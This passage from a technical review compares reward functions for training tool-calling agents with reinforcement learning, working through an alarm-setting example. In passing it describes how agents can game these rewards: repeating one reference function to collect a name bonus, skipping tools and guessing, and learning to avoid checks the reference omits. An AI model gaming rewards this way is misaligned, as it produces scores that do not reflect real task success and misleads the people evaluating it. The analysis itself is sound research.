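Function names can also be useful as part of a larger reward. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) adds a bonus equal to the share of calls whose names appear in the reference, because its models learned to write valid calls well before they reliably chose the right tools. Removing the bonus lowered the aggregate result on three benchmarks by about 9 points. An agent could get the full bonus by calling one function from the reference, such as AddAlarm, ten times, but a separate penalty limits extra calls. In a four-call task, the penalty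 starts after two extra calls.

Two studies of image tools tested rewards for using a tool at all. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for correct answers often skipped the tools and guessed. Adding a reward for tool use led to more calls, but some were noisy or redundant. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), a small bonus for responses that called a zoom tool and gave the right answer changed how the models used the tool. But training did more to reduce the harm from unhelpful calls than to help the models solve problems they couldn't solve without the tool.

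### Rewards that include arguments or outcomes

*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) uses a reward with a weight of 0.2 for a valid format, 0.3 for names and 0.5 for arguments, and subtracts 0.1 for each call beyond the number in the reference. Here is how it scores some runs of the alarm task:

| Run | Name-only F1 | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both alarm times are wrong | 1 | 0.875 |
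| One alarm is missing | 0.857 | 0.925 |
| The agent skips an unnecessary login | 0.857 | 0.925 |
| The agent uses an equivalent tool | 0.75 | 0.925 |
| The agent makes a harmless check | 0.889 | 0.9 |

The run with the wrong times now scores lowest, which is an improvement. But a run that forgets an alarm still scores higher than one that makes a harmless check, because the argument score averages only the calls that match.

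*ToolRL* (2025) gives tool names much less weight. A run can earn one point for its set of tool names, one point per call for the argument names, and one point for each correct value. The alarm task has four calls with 12 arguments in total, so tool names account for only one of the 17 available points. *GDPO* (2026) gives the full formula, which converts the total to a scale from −3 to 3. A perfect run scores 3, and the run with both times wrong scores 2.29. A run with the right tool and argument names but no correct values scores −1.24. Every value counts equally, so a wrong meeting room loses as many points as a wrong alarm time.

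Adding up points in this way can give an agent credit for correct arguments in a call to the wrong function. *MATCH* (2026) avoids this by counting arguments only if the tool name is right. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* also describes a stricter, all-or-nothing reward, in which an attempt earns 1 only if every reference call has a match with the right name and arguments. An agent that sets the wrong alarm times then earns nothing, but so does an agent that uses an equivalent tool or skips a login.

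Rewarding only the outcome would treat all valid routes equally, but it would give the model little information about which calls to change. According to Repantis and colleagues, this was too little information to improve the choice of tools in the ToolRL experiments.

Later results are less clear. *ToolOPD* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. Before this training, the model averaged 17.3 on three benchmarks. It averaged 19.9 with a standard method that gives one reward for the whole run, 18.1 with MatchTIR, which pairs the agent's calls with reference calls, and 17.5 with ToolRL. On a smaller model, the three methods were within half a point of each other. The methods differ in more than their rewards, so these results don't show which reward is best.

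*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* uses the same scoring function for training rewards and evaluation, so a higher score after training could mean that the model fills in arguments more accurately, or that it has learned to avoid checks that the reference leaves out. Inspecting the final state of the user's alarms and meetings would help distinguish the two.
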